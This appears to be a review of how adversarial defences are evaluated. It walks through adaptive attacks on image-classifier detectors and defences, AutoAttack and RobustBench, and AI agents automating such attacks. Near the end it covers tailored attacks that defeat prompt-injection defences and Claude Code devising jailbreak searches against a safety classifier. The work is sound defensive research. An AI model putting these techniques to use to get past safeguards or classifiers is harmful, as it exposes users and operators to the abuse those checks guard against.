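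A similar problem arises in privacy research on model inversion attacks, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data. Developers built defences that alter the gradients these attacks use, then tested them with fixed attacks at fixed settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) concludes that these defences may appear to protect privacy only because the evaluation missed a weakness that remains, and that they should have to withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

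## Attacks built for one defence

To build an adaptive attack, a researcher works out why the usual attacks fail on a particular defence and then designs one that doesn't fail for that reason. Developers are now expected to try this on their own defences before publishing. Many have done it badly, so a paper that reports an adaptive attack can still greatly overstate how robust the defence is.

### Ten detectors from 2017

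Developers of early defences tried to make models label adversarial examples correctly, with little success. They then turned to detecting and rejecting these examples, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner first tested ten detectors of adversarial examples with a strong general-purpose attack that took no account of the detector. Six did much worse than their developers had believed they would. Carlini and Wagner then wrote an attack for each detector, and these attacks beat all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

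Most of the work went into the loss function. The basic attack looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where the first term is the squared ℓ2 size of the change and ℓ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between the two. To fool a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose the classifier's highest score for a picture is 5, and the detector outputs a number d that is positive when it is suspicious. The extra class gets the score 5 × (1 + d). If d is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and wins. If d is −0.2, it scores 4 and loses. An attack that makes "dog" the winner in this enlarged classifier has therefore fooled the detector too. Against one detector for MNIST digits it worked every time, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network.

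The same construction failed against a detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. The detector runs the network many times with different neurons off and flags a picture if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, so a developer who stopped there could have truthfully reported that the defence caught most adaptive attacks.

Carlini and Wagner found that no single value of c kept the search in balance, because the detector works with the network's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude. They dropped the extra class and added up the ordinary loss over many copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of neurons turned off. A picture that gets the attacker's label from every copy will probably get it whichever neurons are off, which leaves no variation for the detector to measure. This attack succeeded 98% of the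 time, but it needed larger changes (3.68 on MNIST, and about five times the usual size on CIFAR-10, though still invisible there). Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten not completely broken.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Adaptive testing then spread quickly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the tests had become reliable, they chose thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, each built on a different idea. Three of the papers contained no explicit adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences, and the developers of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked. (The others never replied.)

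These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, within the threat model of each defence:

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removed a numerically unstable last step |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Searched for longer, then in a different way |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Included the whole defence in the gradient |
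| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaged over the defence's randomness |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The same |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 30% | 11% | Aimed at each wrong class in turn |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 55% | 37% | The same |

A defence could be circumvented and still keep some accuracy. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, kept 43.9%. But the network it was added to had 42.5% accuracy under attack without it, so nearly all of the robustness came from that network.

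### How to build an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues describe their false starts as well as the attacks that worked, which makes their method easy to follow. They start with both the defence's paper and its code, because the code sometimes does something the paper doesn't mention. The code for the error-correcting defence, for example, applied several logarithms and exponentials in a row. These made the gradient unreliable, but an attacker could leave them out.

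Reading also helps identify which parts of a complicated defence matter. One defence combined three networks and computed four quantities for every class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four differed much between classes, and an attack on that quantity alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%.

The next step is to form a hypothesis about why earlier attacks failed. Ensemble diversity trains a group of networks to differ in their second-ranked predictions. The hypothesis here was that its developers had stopped the search too early, after only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack from three starting points reduced it to 7%. A different method, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original,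 reduced it to zero.

Then the attacker needs a **loss** that measures success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and several developers had used inconsistent ones. The second version of asymmetrical adversarial training has a separate network for each class and answers with the class whose network gives the highest score. Its developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Adding 2 to every score triples this loss, from 1 to 3, but the answer is still cat. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target, such as dog, and raised its score minus the highest of the others. Adding 2 to every score leaves this difference at −2, and once the difference passes zero, the answer is dog. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result.

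After choosing a loss, the attacker chooses an **optimiser**, usually gradient descent, though that isn't always the best. Hu and colleagues' 2019 detector flags a picture if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. Natural pictures tend to pass both checks. The developers' own adaptive attack added together four loss terms, which are hard to minimise simultaneously. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the network was very confident about, then moved it back along a straight line towards the original picture. The picture takes too many steps to relabel if it is too close to the confident end, and noise disturbs it if it is too close to the point where the label flips. A binary search usually finds a point in between that passes both checks. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10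 to 0%, with no detections.

If the attack fails, the evaluator should use the failure to form a new hypothesis and start again. Tramèr and colleagues want attacks to be as simple as possible mainly because an attack with one loss term and one search method leaves only a few things to check when it fails. It is hard to know when to stop. They stopped at 37% for asymmetrical adversarial training partly because doubling the steps and restarting ten times gained only about one more point.

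### k-Winners-Take-All

In many neural networks, a neuron's output passes through a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs in a whole layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose k is 1 and a layer outputs 0.50 and 0.49. The layer keeps the 0.50 and sets the other output to zero. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second output to 0.51, the layer keeps that one instead. When the next layer multiplies the first output by 10 and the second by −10 and adds them, its result jumps from 5.0 to −5.1. A large network has so many of these jumps that the gradient at one picture gives almost no information about the network's output on pictures a short distance away.

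Xiao and colleagues masked gradients on purpose. They knew that BPDA had defeated earlier attempts, but they knew of no smooth substitute for their own function and expected the errors of any substitute to build up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, their strongest attack left their network with 13.1% accuracy and an ordinary one with 0%. Adversarial training raised these figures to 50.7% and 43.6%.

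Their only black-box attacks were transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues consider these too weak to be conclusive. Even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. When they plotted the loss near an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient accurately describes the flat stretch but doesn't show the attacker where the jumps are.

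A loss that changes in small jumps can still have a clear slope when averaged over a wide enough area. The final attack therefore estimated the average slope over a whole neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 iterations. This takes many evaluations, about two million per picture, but the threat model allows it. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it.

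### Adversarial training with a weak attack

Ordinary adversarial training had scored 43.6% in the developers' own tests, compared with 0.16% here, so adding the new function removed nearly all of that robustness.

As with thermometer encoding, the likely cause is training against a weak attack. Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the average of

max_{r ∈ S} L(x + r, y),

the loss under the worst allowed change to each picture. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network, so each training step uses whatever change r_a the attack finds, and the quantity that training actually reduces is the average of L(x + r_a, y). With a good attack, the two are close. With an attack that can't see where it is going, r_a may be little better than random noise, and the network learns to cope with noise. Training then does nothing about the changes that a better attack would find.

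ME-Net deletes random pixels from a picture and reconstructs it before classifying it. Its developers used BPDA in training but computed each gradient for a single random deletion. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients across 40 deletions at each attack step, the adversarially trained version had 32% accuracy, compared with more than 40% for the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training. But ME-Net did provide some robustness without adversarial training, apparently because training on damaged pictures had made the classifier itself harder to attack.

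Developers can easily miss this kind of harm. Under the attacks Xiao and colleagues used, their function appeared to improve adversarial training by seven points. A fair comparison needs the strongest available attack on each model, and the strongest attack on one may be useless against the other.

### The Odds detector

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) presents a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. The detector adds random noise to a picture many times and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls relative to the scores of the other classes. The noise makes little difference to natural pictures, but it tends to push the scores of adversarial examples back towards the true class.

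Roth and colleagues' detector caught 99% of ordinary PGD examples on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of natural images. When they tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence, detection fell to 71.4%, which they still thought remarkably high.

Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's measurement into two parts. Call the predicted class's score minus a rival's score its lead. The detector compares the lead on the original picture with the average lead under noise, and flags the picture if the drop is too large. With invented numbers and a limit of 1, it works like this:

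| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial, from PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Adversarial, smallest possible change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial, from PGD averaged over noise | 20 | 17 | 3 |

PGD pushes the wrong class's score as high as it can, which gives that class an unnaturally large lead over the others. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just after the label flips, so noise easily flips it back. The attack by Roth and colleagues averages PGD over noise, which makes the wrong label more stable but leaves the lead suspiciously large. An adversarial example gets past the detector only if both its lead and its stability under noise are ordinary.

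Tramèr and colleagues got both by copying. They took a natural picture x_t from another class and searched for a small change that gave the attacked picture the same scores, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the list of scores for all classes. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. Averaging this new objective over noise brought detection to 0%, which is lower than the false alarm rate on natural pictures. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found a very similar attack independently.

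The result applies to the detector as Roth and colleagues built it, on an ordinary classifier. Matching another picture's scores is much harder on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work on one.

### Why reusing an attack is not adaptation

Roth and colleagues had made a serious attempt to attack their own defence. They used the method that Carlini and Wagner had used against dropout in 2017, computing each PGD step from 100 noisy copies of the picture. They also tried following the gradient through their statistical test, but this worked less well.

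The recipe beat the dropout detector because that detector looked only for random changes in the answers, which averaging prevents. The Odds detector also reacts to unusual confidence, which averaging does not address. Averaging still worked when Tramèr and colleagues combined it with a different objective, in the attack that reached 0% detection. An attack is adaptive if it targets the reason a particular defence works, even if none of its parts are new. Most of the thirteen attacks used only tools that were already well known.

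Tramèr and colleagues suggest, as an informal rule, that for any attack somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding a network's final scores very finely hardly ever changes its answers, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Plain PGD then fails, even though practically every adversarial example still works. Surviving the attacks that broke earlier defences is therefore little more than a useful sanity check.

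Critics can also make mistakes in their attacks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code let pixels change by up to 160/255, although the stated budget was 8/255. With the budget enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness. An attacker should always check that the final images are inside the perturbation set.

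### The Sabre dispute

Sabre is a defence that filters and reconstructs a picture before classification. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. The summary of their talk describes attackers who may have complete knowledge of the model.

Some of the results reported for Sabre could not be right. One was an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), Nicholas Carlini also points to a test in which Sabre was more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre removes noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

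A separate paper by Carlini (2024) describes the several rounds of repairs that followed. The original test code used BPDA on a step that didn't need it, so it followed a poor gradient when a good one was available. Correcting one line reduced accuracy to 0%. Diallo and Patras said the released code had been incomplete, and they added a component that rounds pixel values. Rounding does need BPDA, but this time the test code left it out. Another one-line change brought robust accuracy below the baseline. A third version, in late May 2024, made much larger changes, and accuracy fell to 0% when Carlini disabled one line during the attack.

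The two sides also disagreed about whether the new components belonged to the defence that the conference had accepted. Diallo and Patras said they had left these components out of the paper because space was short and the components weren't fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that if the defence fails without a component, the paper has to describe it. That seems right, since readers can't evaluate a defence from a paper that leaves out something the defence needs.

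Papers also differ on what counts as an adaptive test. In *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), an adaptive black-box attacker trains a substitute network on the defended model's answers and attacks the substitute. The procedure is the same for every defence, and only the substitute changes. This is a good test (seven of the nine defences studied gave only marginal protection), but it doesn't require the tester to work out how a particular defence might fail.

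A developer could avoid the question of what counts as adaptive by claiming robustness only to a listed set of attacks. This has some merit, because developers can't test attacks that nobody has invented, and a claim about named attacks is easy to check. Many real attackers probably download a standard tool and give up if it fails. A defence should also be judged only against its stated threat model.

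But a list of attacks is a poor substitute for a threat model, which limits what attackers know and can do, because real attackers have no reason to use only the methods on the list. The developer of the network with finely rounded scores could truthfully claim that it resists a list containing only plain PGD, but this wouldn't make the network any safer. A developer can still usefully report that certain attacks failed, as long as the paper doesn't present this as security against an informed attacker.

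Sabre failed under any definition of "adaptive". The first attack to break it used the developers' own attack code with one line corrected, so the original version failed a test they had chosen. A later version could conceivably work, but the published results give no reason to expect it.

These image defences all date from before 2025, and the weakness they were meant to fix is still there. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and showed the altered pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks aimed to make the systems misidentify people or to evade content filters, and they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time without being adapted to any of the systems. Nasr and colleagues report that developers of language model defences still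 typically test them with fixed lists of attacks or with weak searches.

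## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which few experts volunteer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier website, RobustML, that listed defences and relied on outsiders to submit attacks on them. It received too few to give an up-to-date picture of the field. A standard suite avoids this problem by running the same attacks with the same settings on every defence. Unlike a static attack set, it searches for new adversarial examples on each model.

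Testing networks with the same suite makes their scores comparable and takes a modest amount of computation. In tests that Scionis and colleagues ran in 2026, AutoAttack, the standard suite for image classifiers, needed at most about 7,600 passes through the network per picture. The adaptive attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed about two million evaluations. A suite with no settings to choose is also hard to run badly, which matters because many developers had chosen bad settings.

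### AutoAttack's four attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks. The user supplies only a model, some images, a distance measure and a limit on how far each image may be changed.

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size α in every round, and a poor choice of α can make it fail. The new versions, called Auto-PGD or APGD, start with a step size of twice the budget and check their progress at set points. In a 100-round attack, these checks come after rounds 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the rounds since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if the highest loss has stopped rising.

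One version of APGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. This loss fails on overconfident networks. If a network scores a picture of a cat 500 for cat, 100 for dog and 0 for fox, the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A graphics processor's usual arithmetic rounds this to zero, making the gradient zero too. Dividing all three scores by 100 would leave every answer the same and give the attack a usable gradient.

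The other version uses a loss that such scaling doesn't affect, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i ≠ y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the true label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat, DLR is −(500 − 100)/(500 − 0) = −0.8. Dividing the scores by 100 gives −(5 − 1)/(5 − 0), which is also −0.8. DLR becomes positive once the predicted label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine likely wrong classes in turn.

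The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence masks them. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the network's scores closer to a mistake.

Results for five CIFAR-10 networks show why the suite needs attacks that work differently. The first network, by Madry and colleagues, uses ordinary adversarial training. The others come from Atzmon, Pang, Chan and Xiao and their colleagues, and the last of them is a k-Winners-Take-All network. The ℓ∞ budget is about 8/255, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

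| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

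On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give results within a point of each other. On each of the others, at least one attack fails badly. Cross-entropy APGD barely lowers accuracy on the second and third networks, Square Attack does poorly on the fourth, and FAB finds no adversarial examples on the fifth. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. On the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some network.

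### The 2020 re-evaluation

Those 49 networks came from papers at recent leading conferences. For 48 of them, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that from an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences. They averaged gradients over 20 draws and found lower accuracy than reported every time.

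The new scores also changed the ranking. Among the 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 at exactly 8/255, the one with the highest reported accuracy (68.7%) scored 36.45% under AutoAttack and fell to 17th place. Seven networks with better reported results than ordinary adversarial training did worse than it under AutoAttack. Readers who relied on the figures reported in each paper would have picked the wrong methods to build on.

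Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. For example, AutoAttack left the k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy in their tests, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for this defence reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to nearly zero.

### RobustBench and its admission rules

RobustBench turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard, which in its first paper already covered more than 120 evaluations. Each table fixes a dataset and a threat model. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, and for ImageNet the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The attacker has white-box access. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, and developers must publish a paper and share the trained network with them. (Without the network, an entry can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.)

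A defence must also meet three technical conditions:

- Its gradients are not zero in general, which rules out methods such as thermometer encoding.
- It gives the same output each time for the same picture, which rules out random resizing and diffusion purification.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying, which rules out methods such as Defense-GAN.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. They accept that the limits may bias the leaderboard. Because of the limits, AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard comes from deterministic networks, so it gives little reason to trust an AutoAttack score that developers report for a purifier.

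The suite can overestimate the robustness of even an admissible defence, so RobustBench flags suspicious results. Square Attack runs last, on the images that survived the three white-box attacks. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, the software flags the result as possibly unreliable, because a black-box attack has succeeded where attacks using more information about the model failed. The k-Winners-Take-All network was the only flagged entry when the paper came out. Restarting Square Attack 30 times confirmed the problem by lowering the network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%, but this was still well above its accuracy under the adaptive attack.

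### The top scores

RobustBench's leading entry on CIFAR-10, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, is a large network from a 2024 paper on scaling laws, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It labels 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. The latter score is about seven points higher than the March 2021 leader's 66.56%, but the network still mislabels more than a quarter of pictures when an attacker can make changes this small.

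An adapted attack can change the order at the top of the leaderboard, as it did for the second-place entry. MeanSparse, also from 2024, adds an operation to the leading network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack alone is 75.28%, which is 1.6 points above the leading network and would put it first. APGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the leading network. RobustBench shows both figures and ranks the entry by the lower one.

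ImageNet scores are lower even though the ℓ∞ budget is half as large. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet models on 1,000 images, and the best had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much accuracy models lose on unaltered pictures when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers can't compare them with similar undefended networks. The paper finds that newer defences have narrowed the accuracy gap, but that it remains substantial on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

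### One budget and one distance measure

A leaderboard score applies to one perturbation set, so models with similar scores can differ widely in their robustness to other perturbations. The tests by Scionis and colleagues include two ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ changes, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Debenedetti and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, their ℓ∞ accuracies are almost the same, at 45.2% and 46.0%. Against ℓ1 changes of up to 40, however, the Chen model has 8.6% accuracy and the Debenedetti model 36.0%. Against ℓ2 changes of up to 3, they have 6.5% and 27.5%.

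The CIFAR-10 models show the same weakness more uniformly. The three with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy in this comparison, between 66.5% and 67.8%, had only 9.1% to 11.3% against ℓ1 changes of up to 12. (MultiRobustBench and other leaderboards that cover several attack families address this problem directly.)

Scionis and colleagues deal with the choice of budget by using minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes a mistake, as FAB does. If d(x) is the smallest successful change found for picture x, the measured accuracy at any budget is

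ρ(ε) = the share of pictures with d(x) > ε.

Suppose the smallest changes found that make a model misclassify five pictures are 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. The model's accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 2/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255. One set of searches gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, whereas AutoAttack has to be run again for each budget.

Different attacks find the smallest change that fools a model on different pictures, so Scionis and colleagues combine several attacks and keep the best result for each picture. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, but only for a fixed budget. Scionis and colleagues' method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack most improves the curves per extra pass through the network. The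 ensembles were built using 17 models and did almost as well on 13 others.

With 12,000 passes per picture, the ensembles compare with AutoAttack like this on the 13 new models, at the standard budgets:

| Measure | Models where the ensemble did at least as well | Mean difference in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

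Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensemble's lower ℓ2 results show that AutoAttack's ℓ2 scores were somewhat too high. For one ImageNet model, the ensemble reduced accuracy from AutoAttack's 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack remains slightly stronger under ℓ∞, the measure most developers use for training and testing, so this comparison gives no reason to think the leading ℓ∞ scores are badly wrong.

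The curves can also save work. More computation can only lower a measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if a test using little computation already puts its curve below an established defence's full result. The new defence would also score lower under the full ensemble, but it might still be the more robust of the two, since a better attack could defeat the established one.

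Their ensembles are also fixed suites, and are narrower than AutoAttack in that they contain only white-box attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles do not faithfully test defences that mask gradients.

### Fitting a defence to the suite

Once developers know which attacks a defence will face, they can design it for those attacks. Croce and colleagues worried about this from the start, and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks partly for this reason.

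A team can overfit to a standard attack suite without intending to cheat. Suppose it trains ten versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. Nine might score 50% on AutoAttack, while the tenth scores 54% because its gradients happen to mislead the attacks. The team publishes the tenth. The more versions people try, the more likely it is that the best score comes partly from a weakness in the test.

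Even a respected training method can cause accidental masking of this kind. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that TRADES, long a standard point of comparison, masks gradients under some settings of its batch size, its learning rate and β, the weight on its penalty for shifts in the output. This result does not discredit every network trained with TRADES, but each one still has to be checked, despite the method's reputation.

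Their check uses the First-Order Stationarity Condition, which asks whether an attack has finished its search. If g is the gradient at the attacked picture and r is the change made so far, then under an ℓ∞ budget the measure is

ε · Σ|g_i| − Σ g_i r_i.

This measures how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation set if the gradient stayed the same. It is zero when the attack has moved every pixel as far as possible in the direction of the gradient. A large value means the search stopped early or the gradient keeps changing direction. The measure is also zero if the gradient is zero, so it can't detect masking by rounding. Li and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the training pictures to reduce the masking.

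Other general-purpose attacks have improved on AutoAttack. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that splits the loss into parts, because the gradient of one part can mask that of the other. It beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A fixed suite will therefore become a weaker test over time, but changing it often makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Croce and colleagues' policy is to replace AutoAttack if another attack without settings to tune is consistently better and needs a similar amount of computation.

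### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. At the time, automation meant a fixed program such as AutoAttack. The claim is worth testing again now that AI agents can read and write code, since an agent can in principle study each defence and write a different attack for it.

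*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break defences for image classifiers. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, either the original research code or someone else's version of it, and 24 simplified defences from an online course on testing robustness. An agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defence. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

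Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published the final version in July 2025 with results for stronger agents. These are the shares of defences broken in the two versions, in per cent:

| Agent | Simplified code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 do about equally well on the simplified exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences in research code. Testing on the exercises alone would not have shown most of this difference.

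Much of the gap comes from ordinary software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and succeeded in attacking 11. No agent in the March 2025 tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Carlini and colleagues also struggled with such code, and could reproduce only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code.

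But the agents also failed at the part Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. When a defence masked its gradients and the attack made no progress, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. In one case it replaced the problematic step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples.

The 37% is not the share of defences that can be broken. A network with ordinary adversarial training classifies 44.0% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, just over half of the 87.1% it classifies correctly without an attack, so an agent that attacked it perfectly might still get no credit. Agents have also become far better at long programming tasks since mid-2025, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

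More recent tests concern defences for language models. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025), coding assistants read the code of three defences against prompt injection, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%. *AutoDojo* (2026) used a language model to improve planted instructions with few queries. It tested five defences that had stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and its attacks achieved substantial success against all of them except Progent.

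Agents can also invent better general-purpose search methods. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, had Claude Code repeatedly propose, program and test improvements to existing white-box attacks on language models. Its best attack succeeded on up to 40% of dangerous requests to GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with at most 10% for earlier methods. Some of the methods also worked on a model and task that the agents had not used to develop them.

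As of 2026, the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is too strong. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes agents carrying out the main steps of an adaptive attack, from reading the defence to exploiting its assumptions. The reasoning behind the claim still applies to fixed attack programs, because a defence can fail in a way that no attack in the suite tests.

As with any other attack, an agent's failure to break a defence means little unless the agent usually breaks weak ones. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences in the exercises but only 37% of those in research code, so a developer who judged it by the exercises would put far too much trust in its failures on research code.

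## Language-model defences under stronger attackers

A test of an image defence fixes what the attacker may do and what counts as success. For example, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the attack succeeds if the label is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that research on attacking and defending language models no longer fixes either, and so may be making no real progress. For the reasons they give, a robustness figure for a language model needs even more description than one for an image classifier.

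### What changes with text

Image attacks are limited to small changes because the correct label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct, so the change must be small enough that the picture still shows a cat. Jailbreaks don't need this limit because a model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter what the user types. There is no original text to stay close to, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything.

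Even a threat model that allows any attack needs exceptions. A user can get harmful output by pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, but this reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues say there is no clear standard for which prompts count as valid attacks. Some threat models for language models also let the attacker retrain the model. Allowing this for an image classifier would make attacks trivial, because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

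Language models also have no single task, so accuracy on one test set doesn't measure their usefulness the way it does for a classifier. A language model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, and an evaluator therefore has to check that a defended model still does the many jobs people use it for.

Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. An attacker can maximise an image classifier's loss directly, but no formula defines "harmful", so programs that search for jailbreaks often optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply starts by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random, partly because text is discrete, and say that the best attacks often come from human experts. With images, short programs found adversarial examples far better than any person could.

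One objection to the paper is that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to real ones, which are inevitably messier. Rando and colleagues see value in demonstrating real weaknesses, but want papers that aim at scientific understanding to study narrower problems with precise definitions. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors because some outputs are never acceptable. Their reply is that an attacker can split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the progress is against typical attacks and that the worst case has barely improved.

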